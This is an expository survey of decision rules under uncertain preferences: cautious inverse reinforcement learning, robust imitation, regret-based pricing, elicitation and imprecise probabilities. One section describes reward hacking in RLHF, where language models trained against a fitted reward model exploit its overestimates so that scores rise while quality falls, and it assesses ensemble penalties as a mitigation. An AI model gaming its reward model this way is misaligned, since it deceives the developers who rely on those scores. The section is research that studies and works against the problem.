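*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of penalising uncertainty. A learner on a grid knows the reward of every square almost exactly, except for one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It watches an expert walk to the goal once, along a route that would make sense whether or not that square was worth crossing. The learner then has to reach the goal from a corner where the shortest route crosses the unknown square.

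Under the posterior mean, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the learner takes the shortcut. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour. The drop implies a standard deviation of about 2.65 in the shortcut's value. Since the detour's value is almost certain, a penalty of slightly more than one standard deviation would be enough to change the route. The example does not show whether the detour was the better choice.

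Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same caution to a robot whose designer forgot something. The designer writes a reward function while thinking of particular surroundings, such as grass and dirt paths. The robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't mention. Instead of taking the function literally, the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that the probability of the designer writing a given function is proportional to

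exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the function produces in the training surroundings),

where β measures the designer's skill. There was no lava in training, so two reward functions that differ only in the value of lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The evidence can't separate them, and the posterior for lava stays as wide as the prior.

A robot that maximised expected reward would use only the posterior mean, so a wide posterior doesn't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead designed a robot that samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. This criterion is the limit of CVaR as the tail share shrinks.

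"Inverse Reward Design" compares a cautious robot with one that takes its reward function literally, using simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The literal robot drove through lava when that was the shorter way, while the cautious robot avoided it. In a second test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one of them read as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, on which both agreed. In a harder version with no lava sensor, the robots had only 50 raw measurements for each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava if the designer's reward function used those measurements directly. Both robots did worse if the designer first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot had to work back from the categories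 to the raw measurements, which made it harder to infer where it should be uncertain.

No robot in these tests planned with the posterior mean, so the tests don't separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of a better posterior. Whether a penalty is needed depends on the prior. If unfamiliar ground is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, its mean is −9.1, and a robot with no penalty would avoid it too. The penalty makes a difference when the prior is symmetric between good and bad surprises. But it then also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be more useful than avoidance.

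A cautious planner also needs a reference point. Suppose option A is better than option B by 10 under one candidate utility function and worse by 1 under another, and the two are equally likely. If we set B to 0 under both candidates, A is worth 10 or −1, so a worst-case planner picks B. If we set A to 0 instead, B is worth −10 or 1, and the same planner picks A. Subtracting one standard deviation from each option's mean produces the same reversal. Yet both versions represent the same preferences, and A's mean advantage is 4.5 in each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot. The average behaviour that the written reward function had produced in training worked best, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

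### Cautious imitation

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise between the mean and the worst case. A learner has a posterior over reward functions and chooses the policy that maximises

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return.

With λ = 1 it maximises the average, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

In the first experiment, a factory owner can replace a machine's parts or leave them alone. Replacing them is expensive. Leaving them alone costs little on average, but that cost is uncertain and could become very large as the machine ages. The experiment used 2,000 sampled reward functions and measured risk over the worst 1% of cases. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced parts, while the policy with λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two before it. Values of λ in between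 greatly improved returns in the worst cases for a small loss in average return.

"Sometimes" here means that the policy randomises, which never helps someone maximising an average but can help a cautious decision maker. If one type of guest gets 1 from fish and 0 from meat, and the other type the reverse, each dish has a worst case of 0. A coin toss between them gives either type an expected utility of ½.

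In the second experiment, a learner watched a demonstrator cross white squares to an exit. It then had to reach the exit from a region where the shortest path crossed red squares of unknown reward. The policy for the mean reward function took the shortcut. When Brown and colleagues measured total return, the most cautious policy still crossed one red square, because white squares might also have low rewards and the long way round has many of them. When they measured the return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, the most cautious policy avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had visited only white squares and low rewards for white would have reduced both returns.

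A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), notes that a cautious learner measured against the demonstrator can still outperform the demonstrator where its posterior is confident about which states are good or bad. It imitates the demonstrator only where it is unsure.

Both versions of the method beat two earlier ones on average return and in the tail. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on samples from the same posterior that the learner had used to plan. A policy that maximises CVaR over a posterior is bound to do well in the tail of that posterior, so these scores don't show whether it does well for the actual demonstrator.

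Bajgar and colleagues tested that question on 100 random grids where they knew the true rewards. They planned with posteriors from three methods: a slow, near-exact sampling method; their own faster approximation, QVIRL; and an earlier approximation, AVRIL, whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. For each posterior, they compared the policy that was best for the mean with the one that maximised the average of the worst 10% of cases. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 is the best possible under the true rewards. The last two columns show how every policy performs on the near-exact posterior.

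| Posterior and rule | Return under the true rewards | Posterior average return | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the near-exact posterior, caution lowered the average return by 4.4 points, raised the tail return by 2.2, and hardly changed the return under the true rewards. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the tail return by 0.7, a gain well within the sampling error. Caution helped most with AVRIL, the worst of the three posteriors, where it raised both the average return and the return under the true rewards, the latter by 59 points. Even so, the cautious AVRIL policy did much worse than any policy based on the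 other two posteriors.

### Reward models that later training exploits

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer, and use the answers to fit a reward model that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A single fitted reward model is a point estimate of what people want. Training on its scores favours responses that it scores too highly, so scores can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

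*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gave an early theoretical argument for caution in this setting. It assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features and that people chose according to the noisy-choice formula. One method picks the policy that scores highest under the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward. The paper's pessimistic alternative takes every reward function statistically compatible with the data and scores each policy by its lowest value in that set. This penalises policies most when they rely on rarely compared responses.

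Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options where the maximum-likelihood choice falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic choice's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Maximum likelihood can go wrong when a response is rarely compared. Suppose a response appears in only one comparison, against a rival that is better by 1. With b = 1, it wins 27% of the time, and when it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model allows. More comparisons among the other responses don't correct this.

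The theorem compares pessimism with maximum likelihood, but the posterior mean also corrects the mistake. If the gap between the two responses has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single win raises its mean to only about 0.41. Pessimism's advantage here is that its guarantee doesn't require a prior.

Most later work measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately. Another approach is to use a Bayesian reward model. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that such a model learns a posterior over its weights instead of one setting of them. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that for large models, researchers usually calculate this posterior only for a small part of the network, such as its last layer. It also describes models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. That variance reflects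 noise in people's judgements, so it can remain large however much data there is.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ensemble rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior over a response's reward r with a worse distribution, but pays a price, set by β, for moving away from the original. The cautious score is then

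−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the score is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty is proportional to the variance, not the standard deviation.

Suppose eight members of an ensemble of ten score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

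| β | Exact cautious score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below −1, the lowest score any ensemble member gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed than a variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

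They also derive an optimistic version of the formula by assuming instead that the probability that a response is good grows exponentially with its reward. For a normal posterior, this version adds σ²/(2β) instead of subtracting it. The posterior is the same in both derivations, so the penalty comes from the assumption of an adversary. The usual training objective is linear in the reward, so by the linearity proof, a developer who wants only to maximise the posterior average should use the mean score without adjustment.

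Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. They cite 2024 work by Coste and colleagues, who found that penalties on ensembles reduced reward hacking. They also cite 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found the same, but also found that the worst-case rule did worse than a plain average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also warns that the worst-case rule can lower performance because it is so conservative.

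Disagreement between reward models is often a poor guide to error. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A third, "gold" model supplied the training preferences and stood in for human judgement. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise. On responses designed to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. The paper therefore recommends using disagreement to find adversarial examples rather than penalising it directly during training.

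Ensemble members can also make the same mistake, and then a penalty on their disagreement has no effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members differ from the start of pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some faults. The paper also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using it to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random.

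### The optimizer's curse

If a decision maker estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even when each estimate on its own is unbiased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It explains some of the disappointment with high-scoring options, regardless of the decision maker's attitude to risk.

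Suppose there are ten options whose true values and estimation errors are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is the true value plus the error, so it has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the estimates, so that option's true value averages half of this, or 1.09.

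Using the posterior mean removes the gap without any penalty. With these distributions, the posterior mean of each true value is half its estimate, so the decision maker expects 1.09 from the winner and gets that on average. Also subtracting one posterior standard deviation, 0.71, would lower the prediction to 0.38, which underestimates the winner.

Halving every estimate doesn't change which option ranks first, but the correction does change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. With the same standard normal prior, the posterior means are 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 for A and 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for B, so A is the better choice. Subtracting one error standard deviation from the raw estimates gives 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so A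 still ranks first. A penalty on raw estimates can therefore have a similar effect to a prior, which may explain some of its success against maximum likelihood.

The curse is easy to see in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this selection is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, and subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. It also doesn't shrink a poorly supported score towards a prior unless each member's training already does so.

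The posterior mean removes the curse only if the prior is right. If the ten true values had a standard deviation of 0.5, a decision maker who assumed 1 would expect 0.86 from the top-ranked option and get 0.34. A better prior would correct this directly. A penalty would lower the prediction, but if the estimates were equally reliable, it would not change the choice.

### Does a penalty count caution twice?

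One objection to penalties is that a utility function already includes its owner's attitude to risk, because it is derived from her choices among gambles. The travel agent's client gives the coast a utility of 1, the lake 0.8 and the mountains 0. She therefore prefers a 95% chance of the coast and a 5% chance of the mountains to a certain trip to the lake. A travel agent who subtracts one standard deviation scores this gamble at 0.95 − 0.22 = 0.73 and books the lake, which she likes less. If she dislikes risky holidays, that dislike has already raised her utility for the lake, so the agent has counted it twice.

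This objection is decisive when the penalty applies to gambles over outcomes. But V(a, t) already averages over what might happen to a client of type t, and the penalties in this section apply to how V varies from one type to another. The client doesn't face a gamble over types, because she knows her own tastes. Her utility function doesn't determine how cautious someone else should be when they don't know it.

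Whether to penalise uncertainty then depends on the decision maker's own attitude. A decision maker whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions maximises the average of some function G(V). If G is concave, an extra unit of utility counts for less when it goes to a type who is already well served. The cautious formula from Hahami and colleagues is of this kind, with G(V) = −exp(−V/β). The linearity proof no longer applies, because G is not linear. The formula is consistent, but the objection returns in a different form, because the decision maker's goal is no longer the client's expected utility.

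The other two rules don't satisfy the conditions. The standard-deviation rule can reject a dish that could only please the guest. CVaR violates the condition that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not change the ranking. For example, suppose one dish is worth 1 for certain and another is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Over the worst half of cases, the first scores 1 and the second 0, so CVaR ranks the first higher. Now suppose the kitchen has a 50% chance of burning whichever dish the host picks, in which case the guest gets −5. Both dishes then score −5 over the worst half of cases, so CVaR ranks them equally.

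The effect of a penalty also depends on how the decision maker groups decisions. Suppose 100 guests have independent tastes, and the uncertain dish is worth +1 or −0.6 to each with equal probability. With k = 0.5, a host who considers one guest at a time always serves the plain dish and gets a total of 0. A host who applies the same penalty to the whole evening serves the uncertain dish, because the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, which gives a score of 16. If all 100 guests shared the same unknown taste, the standard deviation would be 80 and the score −20. Caution therefore makes more sense when one mistaken belief affects many decisions than when the mistakes are independent.

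A seller or bargainer can be cautious without counting anything twice, because their payoff is usually money. Someone whose utility is the square root of their income prefers a certain sale at 4.5 to a 50% chance of a sale at 10, even though the uncertain sale earns 5 on average. The right calculation averages the seller's utility of income over the buyer's possible types and needs no separate penalty.

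The most practical defence of penalties is that the posterior may be wrong. Someone who accepts expected utility in principle might still distrust a favourable average that rests on little evidence. The AVRIL result supports this, because caution helped most when the posterior was worst. But a penalty only accounts for uncertainty that the posterior includes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one. If every candidate reward function gives lava the same wrong value, the spread for lava is zero, so no penalty applies and the cautious robot drives through it.

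## The case for choosing without probabilities

Penalising spread still means accepting the posterior's probabilities. Some decision theorists reject those probabilities because the evidence often narrows the other agent's possible utility functions to a set without showing how probable each member is. A client who says she prefers the coast to the mountains rules out every utility function that ranks the mountains higher, but she doesn't reveal how strong her preference is. On this view, the evidence doesn't justify picking one of the remaining functions, as a point estimate does, or giving each an exact weight, as a posterior does.

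The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that it is often hard to justify a degree of belief of 0.75 over one of 0.7497. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of someone who can bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which one. She should presumably give each player a probability of 1/2 in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. The probability of 1/2 doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

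### Regret

The regret of option a, if the other agent has utility function t, is the shortfall from the best option for that function:

max_a′ V(a′, t) − V(a, t).

An option's maximum regret is its largest regret over all the utility functions in the set. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) traces the rule to Leonard Savage's 1951 work, a few years after Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff.

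The travel agent's client could be a coast-lover or a mountain-lover. Booking the coast or the mountains has a regret of 0 if it matches the client's type and 1 if it doesn't. Booking the lake has a regret of 0.2 for either type, so an agent minimizing worst-case regret books the lake.

Minimax regret needs no reference point, unlike worst-case planning. If option A beats option B by 10 under one candidate and loses to it by 1 under another, A's maximum regret is 1 and B's is 10, whichever option is set to 0.

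### Pricing without a prior

A seller has an item that costs nothing to supply and knows only that the buyer's value v is between 0 and 1. Wald's rule ranks all prices equally, because every price earns 0 in the worst case. A seller who knew v would charge v, so a fixed price p has a regret of v − p if the buyer accepts and v if the buyer refuses. The regret can be as large as 1 − p after a sale and almost p after a refusal. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2, where the worst regret is 1/2.

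The seller can do better by choosing the price at random, with density 1/p on the interval from 1/e (about 0.37) to 1. A buyer with a value v above 1/e accepts any price up to v, so the seller's average income from that buyer is

∫ p × (1/p) dp, from 1/e to v, = v − 1/e.

The expected regret is therefore exactly 1/e for any v of at least 1/e. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but the regret is then only v. Randomising lowers the worst expected regret from 0.50 to 0.37. It helps because a fixed price of 1/2 leaves high regret for buyers with values just below 1/2 or near 1, whereas the random price keeps expected regret at or below 1/e for every buyer.

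In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) proves this result, which Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag published in 2008, and shows that no other rule does better. If the buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/(ex) for every x between 1/e and 1, any price in that range earns 1/e on average, and lower prices earn less. The buyer's value averages 2/e, so every pricing rule has an expected regret of at least 1/e against this distribution, and therefore at least that much for some particular value.

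If the seller has a correct prior, the random price earns less on average than the best price under that prior. With a uniform prior on the same range, the best price is 1/2, which earns 0.25 on average, while the random price earns 0.20.

The seller no longer needs a probability distribution over the buyer's value, but the result now depends on the limits of the range assumed for that value. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) covers any range from a to b. If the seller chooses the price at random, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is b/e when a is at most b/e, and a ln(b/a) otherwise.

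| Range of values | Best fixed price | Worst regret, fixed price | Worst regret, random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 5.00 | 3.68 |

Raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.5 makes little difference, but doubling the upper limit doubles both the price and the regret. A seller who thinks a collector might pay 10 has to charge 5, which nobody with a value of 1 would pay.

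The answer also depends on what the seller wants to guarantee. Hartline compares minimax regret with guaranteeing the highest income and with guaranteeing the largest share of the income that an informed seller would earn. For values between 1 and 10, the best rule under each criterion performs as follows:

| Criterion | Guaranteed income | Guaranteed share | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed income | 1.00 | 10% | 9.00 |
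| Largest guaranteed share | 0.30 | 30% | 6.97 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0 | 0% | 3.68 |

The income rule protects the seller against buyers who would pay little, and the regret rule protects against missing out on buyers who would pay a lot. Hartline prefers the share when the scale of the values is unknown, because its guarantee is the same at every scale. But the guaranteed share is 1/(1 + ln(b/a)), which approaches 0 as the lower limit a approaches 0.

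### Asking questions to reduce regret

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use regret both to recommend an option and to decide what to ask next. For example, a travel agent might know only a lower and an upper limit for a client's utility from each of three holidays. If the agent books one holiday instead of another, the regret is at most the other holiday's upper limit minus the booked holiday's lower limit.

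| Holiday | Utility | Maximum regret | If the island is worth more than 6 | If the island is worth less than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resort | 4 to 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Village | 5 to 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Island | 2 to 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The village has the smallest maximum regret, 5, because the island could be worth up to 5 more. Under the "current solution" strategy, the agent considers only these two holidays, picks the one whose utility has the wider range, and asks whether that utility is above the midpoint of its range. In this case, the question is whether the island is worth more than 6. If it is, the agent should book the island, and otherwise the resort. Either answer reduces the minimax regret from 5 to 3. The client doesn't have to name a number, because the agent can phrase the question as a choice between the island and a lottery.

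Subtracting limits no longer works if the client compares two holidays directly. If she says that she prefers the village to the resort, choosing the village over the resort can't cause any regret, although the limits alone would allow a regret of 4. Each comparison is a linear constraint on the utilities, and together the constraints define a region of possible utility functions. A mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) then finds, for a given option, the rival option and the utility function in that region that produce the most regret.

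Finding the option with the smallest maximum regret takes a series of such searches. The method starts with a short list of pairs, each made up of a rival option and a utility function, and picks the option with the smallest maximum regret across the list. It then searches for the pair that gives this option the most regret, adds that pair to the list as a constraint, and picks again. It stops when the search finds no pair that gives more regret than those already listed. Boutilier and colleagues, using only upper and lower limits, applied the method to a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible combinations of features. It took 15 seconds and 63 constraints.

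The questions were tested on 45 simulated users per problem. The figures below are the average minimax regret, as a percentage of the best achievable utility, using the current solution strategy.

| Problem | Regret before any questions | Regret after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost 0 after 160 |
| House buying | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions |

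The interviews were long, but they guaranteed a limit on the possible loss. Once the maximum regret is 2%, even a correct posterior over the remaining utility functions could improve the expected payoff by no more than 2%. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients wanted this kind of limit on the savings they might be missing, and that an assurance about the average did not satisfy them. The prenatal-testing method of Chajewska and colleagues needed far fewer questions, but it was applied to a much smaller problem and limited only the expected loss.

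A simpler strategy always halves the widest range among all the utilities. Unlike the current solution strategy, it guarantees that each round of n questions, where n is the number of unknown utilities, at least halves an upper limit on the regret. With 100 unknowns, 500 questions would reduce that limit to 1/32 of its starting value. But this strategy did much worse in the tests because many of its questions were about combinations that no available product offered. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that low regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. For example, if a fully booked hotel has a cancellation, the agent may have to ask more questions.

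The simulated users also never made mistakes. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which also narrows a set of utility functions through comparisons, assumes error-free answers. With hard constraints, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the client's true utility function. In the noisy-choice model, the same answer would only make that function less probable.

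### Sets of priors

A decision maker can keep the noise model and still refuse to commit to one prior. They start with a set of priors, update each by Bayes' theorem, and calculate the expected payoff of every option under each resulting posterior. Several rules then determine which options are acceptable:

- An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one posterior in the set.
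- An option is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every posterior.
- Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expected payoff is below the lowest expected payoff of some alternative.
- Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

Suppose the travel agent will say only that the prior probability that the client is a coast-lover is between 0.1 and 0.9. The client then chooses the coast over the mountains several times, with precision b = 1 as before.

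| Choices of the coast seen | Probability of a coast-lover | E-admissible bookings | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.90 | Coast, lake, mountains | Lake |
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.96 | Coast, lake | Lake |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.99 | Coast, lake | Lake |
| 3 | 0.69 to 0.99 | Coast, lake | Lake |
| 4 | 0.86 to 1.00 | Coast | Coast |

An agent that started with even odds would have switched to the coast after two choices, but the agent with a set of priors needs four before every posterior favours the coast. If the set had contained every probability strictly between 0 and 1, no number of choices would have been enough.

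When the posteriors disagree, as they do after one, two or three choices, E-admissibility permits either booking without ranking them. The philosopher Isaac Levi narrowed the E-admissible options to those that best preserve future choices, then picked the one with the highest minimum utility. If the coast and the lake leave the agent equally free to change plans, Levi's last step selects the lake, which is never worth less than 0.8. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a recommender that, if it has to stop early, returns an item that is best for some utility function it has not yet ruled out. This is E-admissibility applied to utility functions.

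Maximality permits more options than E-admissibility. Suppose the lake is fully booked before the agent has seen any choices, and the remaining alternative is a town worth 0.4 to either type. Under any prior, either the coast or the mountains has an expected value of at least 0.5. The town is therefore never the best booking, and E-admissibility rejects it. But neither the coast nor the mountains beats the town under every prior, so maximality permits it, and Γ-maximin even recommends it. If the agent can toss a coin between the coast and the mountains, the toss is worth 0.5 to either type, so maximality and Γ-maximin both reject the town.

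Interval dominance is even more permissive. After three choices, a worse room at the coast, worth 0.05 less to both types, has an expected utility between 0.64 and 0.94. Its highest value exceeds the lowest value of every other booking, so the rule permits it even though the better room has a higher expected utility under every posterior. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules and suggests an efficient way to compute the choices they allow.

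Γ-maximin fits a common pattern in people's choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. Γ-maximin produces both choices because the lowest possible probability of winning is 1/3 for red but 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" but 1/3 for "red or yellow".

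The rules can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the travel agent, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, is offered two upgrades in turn. One is worth +1.5 to a coast-lover and −1 to a mountain-lover, and the other is the reverse. Each has an expected value between −0.75 and 1.25, so an agent who considers them separately will reject both under Γ-maximin and may reject both under E-admissibility. But together they are worth 0.5 to either type. An agent with a single probability would always accept at least one of them. Adam Elga has argued that imprecise beliefs violate a principle of rational choice over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not fully established his case. An agent who plans both purchases together avoids the loss, but must know in advance that the second offer is coming.

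### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that minimax regret ignores usable evidence. If someone has chosen the coast ten times in a row, the odds that they are a coast-lover are about 22,000 to 1, starting from an even prior. They could still be a mountain-lover, so a decision maker using minimax regret over the two types still books the lake and gives up almost 0.2 in expected utility. The decision maker could exclude very improbable types, but would need probabilities to identify them.

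Unlikely possibilities can also dominate the decision. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 0.001 probability that the buyer is a collector who would pay 10, and otherwise considers values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A price of 1/2 earns about 0.25 on average. The fixed price with the smallest maximum regret is 5, which earns 0.005 on average.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the decision maker doesn't choose can change the decision. Suppose a curry is worth 6 to one type of guest and 0 to another, and a stew is worth 2 and 3. The curry's maximum regret is 3 and the stew's is 4, so the host serves the curry. If the host could also serve a pie worth 0 to the first type and 8 to the second, the maximum regrets become 8 for the curry, 5 for the stew and 6 for the pie, so the host serves the stew. Adding the pie would never change how a host with a fixed posterior ranks the curry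 and the stew. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that many people consider minimax regret too cautious.

Defenders of these rules reply that the prior is not evidence. A seller who knows only that a buyer's value is between 0.1 and 1 might treat all values in that range as equally likely, and charge 0.50. Another might assume that the value is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4, and likewise for every other doubling, and charge 0.37. Both have the same information, and their prices differ only because they chose different ways to describe ignorance. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that someone who insists on exact probabilities in such a case is "not giving evidence its due". Boutilier and colleagues add that, in practice, reasonable priors over the utility functions of a wide range of users are hard to construct, while limits on individual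 utilities are much easier to obtain.

The reply is strongest when the decision maker has made up the prior. It doesn't apply to Chajewska and colleagues, who estimated their prior from the utility functions of other pregnant women. A rule that ignored those data would discard evidence. The limits of a set can also be as arbitrary as a prior. If the evidence doesn't show whether the highest conceivable value is 1 or 10, the price of 5 comes from the seller's assumption as much as a Bayesian's price does.

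A system can also combine the two approaches. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to choose the questions likely to be most informative, and regret to choose the final option. A poor prior would then lengthen the interview but could not weaken the guarantee on the recommendation.

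## Whether utilities under different hypotheses can be averaged

Averaging over a posterior for another agent's preferences means adding utilities from different hypotheses, and the total depends on how their arbitrary units compare. Minimax regret has the same problem, even though it uses no probabilities, because it compares a shortfall under one hypothesis with a shortfall under another. Under either method, multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by 10 can change the recommended action.

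A seller, who averages money, avoids this problem, but an assistant does not. Suppose a host can serve one of four dishes and has two hypotheses about the guest:

| | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the utilities are averaged as given, A has a mean of 0.48 and B and C have 0.52, so the host serves B or C. If we multiply the utilities under hypothesis 1 by 1.1, they still describe the same guest, but A's mean rises to 0.53 and the host serves A. Multiplying the odds of hypothesis 1 by 1.1 would change the decision in the same way, because the average depends only on the product of probability and utility. Even a perfect posterior is therefore not enough to choose between A and B.

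### When an average has a meaning

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studies an option's "expected expected utility", which is its expected utility under each hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. He notes that games of incomplete information and several methods for choosing questions rely on this quantity, although it depends on how each utility function is written. He looks to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which it leads to sensible decisions.

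The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms go part of the way. Imagine that the decision maker can rank lotteries whose prizes are pairs, each made up of an outcome x and the type t of the agent who receives it. If these rankings satisfy the axioms, the decision maker maximises the expected value of some function V(x, t). If the decision maker also accepts each type's own ranking of lotteries, V must have the form

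V(x, t) = α_t u_t(x) + β_t, with α_t > 0.

The weights α_t affect the choice, but the constants β_t don't, because no option changes the probability of a type. A coherent decision maker therefore has some set of weights, but can't derive them from the other agent's choices, because that agent never chooses between being one type and another.

We can fix the weights by also assuming that every type has the same best and worst outcomes, and that the decision maker thinks getting the best instead of the worst matters equally for every type. We can then assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 for every type. For a patient, they might be full health and death. If a treatment has utility 0.9 for one type and 0.6 for another, the first would consider it as good as a 90% chance of full health, with death otherwise, and the second as good as a 60% chance. If the two types are equally likely, the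 treatment's mean utility is 0.75, which means it is as good as a 75% chance of full health.

Researchers often build this assumption into their definitions. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) considers only utility functions that equal 0 at the lowest outcome and 1 at the highest. Its outcomes are amounts of a single quantity, and no candidate prefers less to more, so they all share the same endpoints. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* sorts patients into groups with similar utility functions. It says that two functions can be compared only if they have the same zero point and scale, and it assumes that the functions in its database already do.

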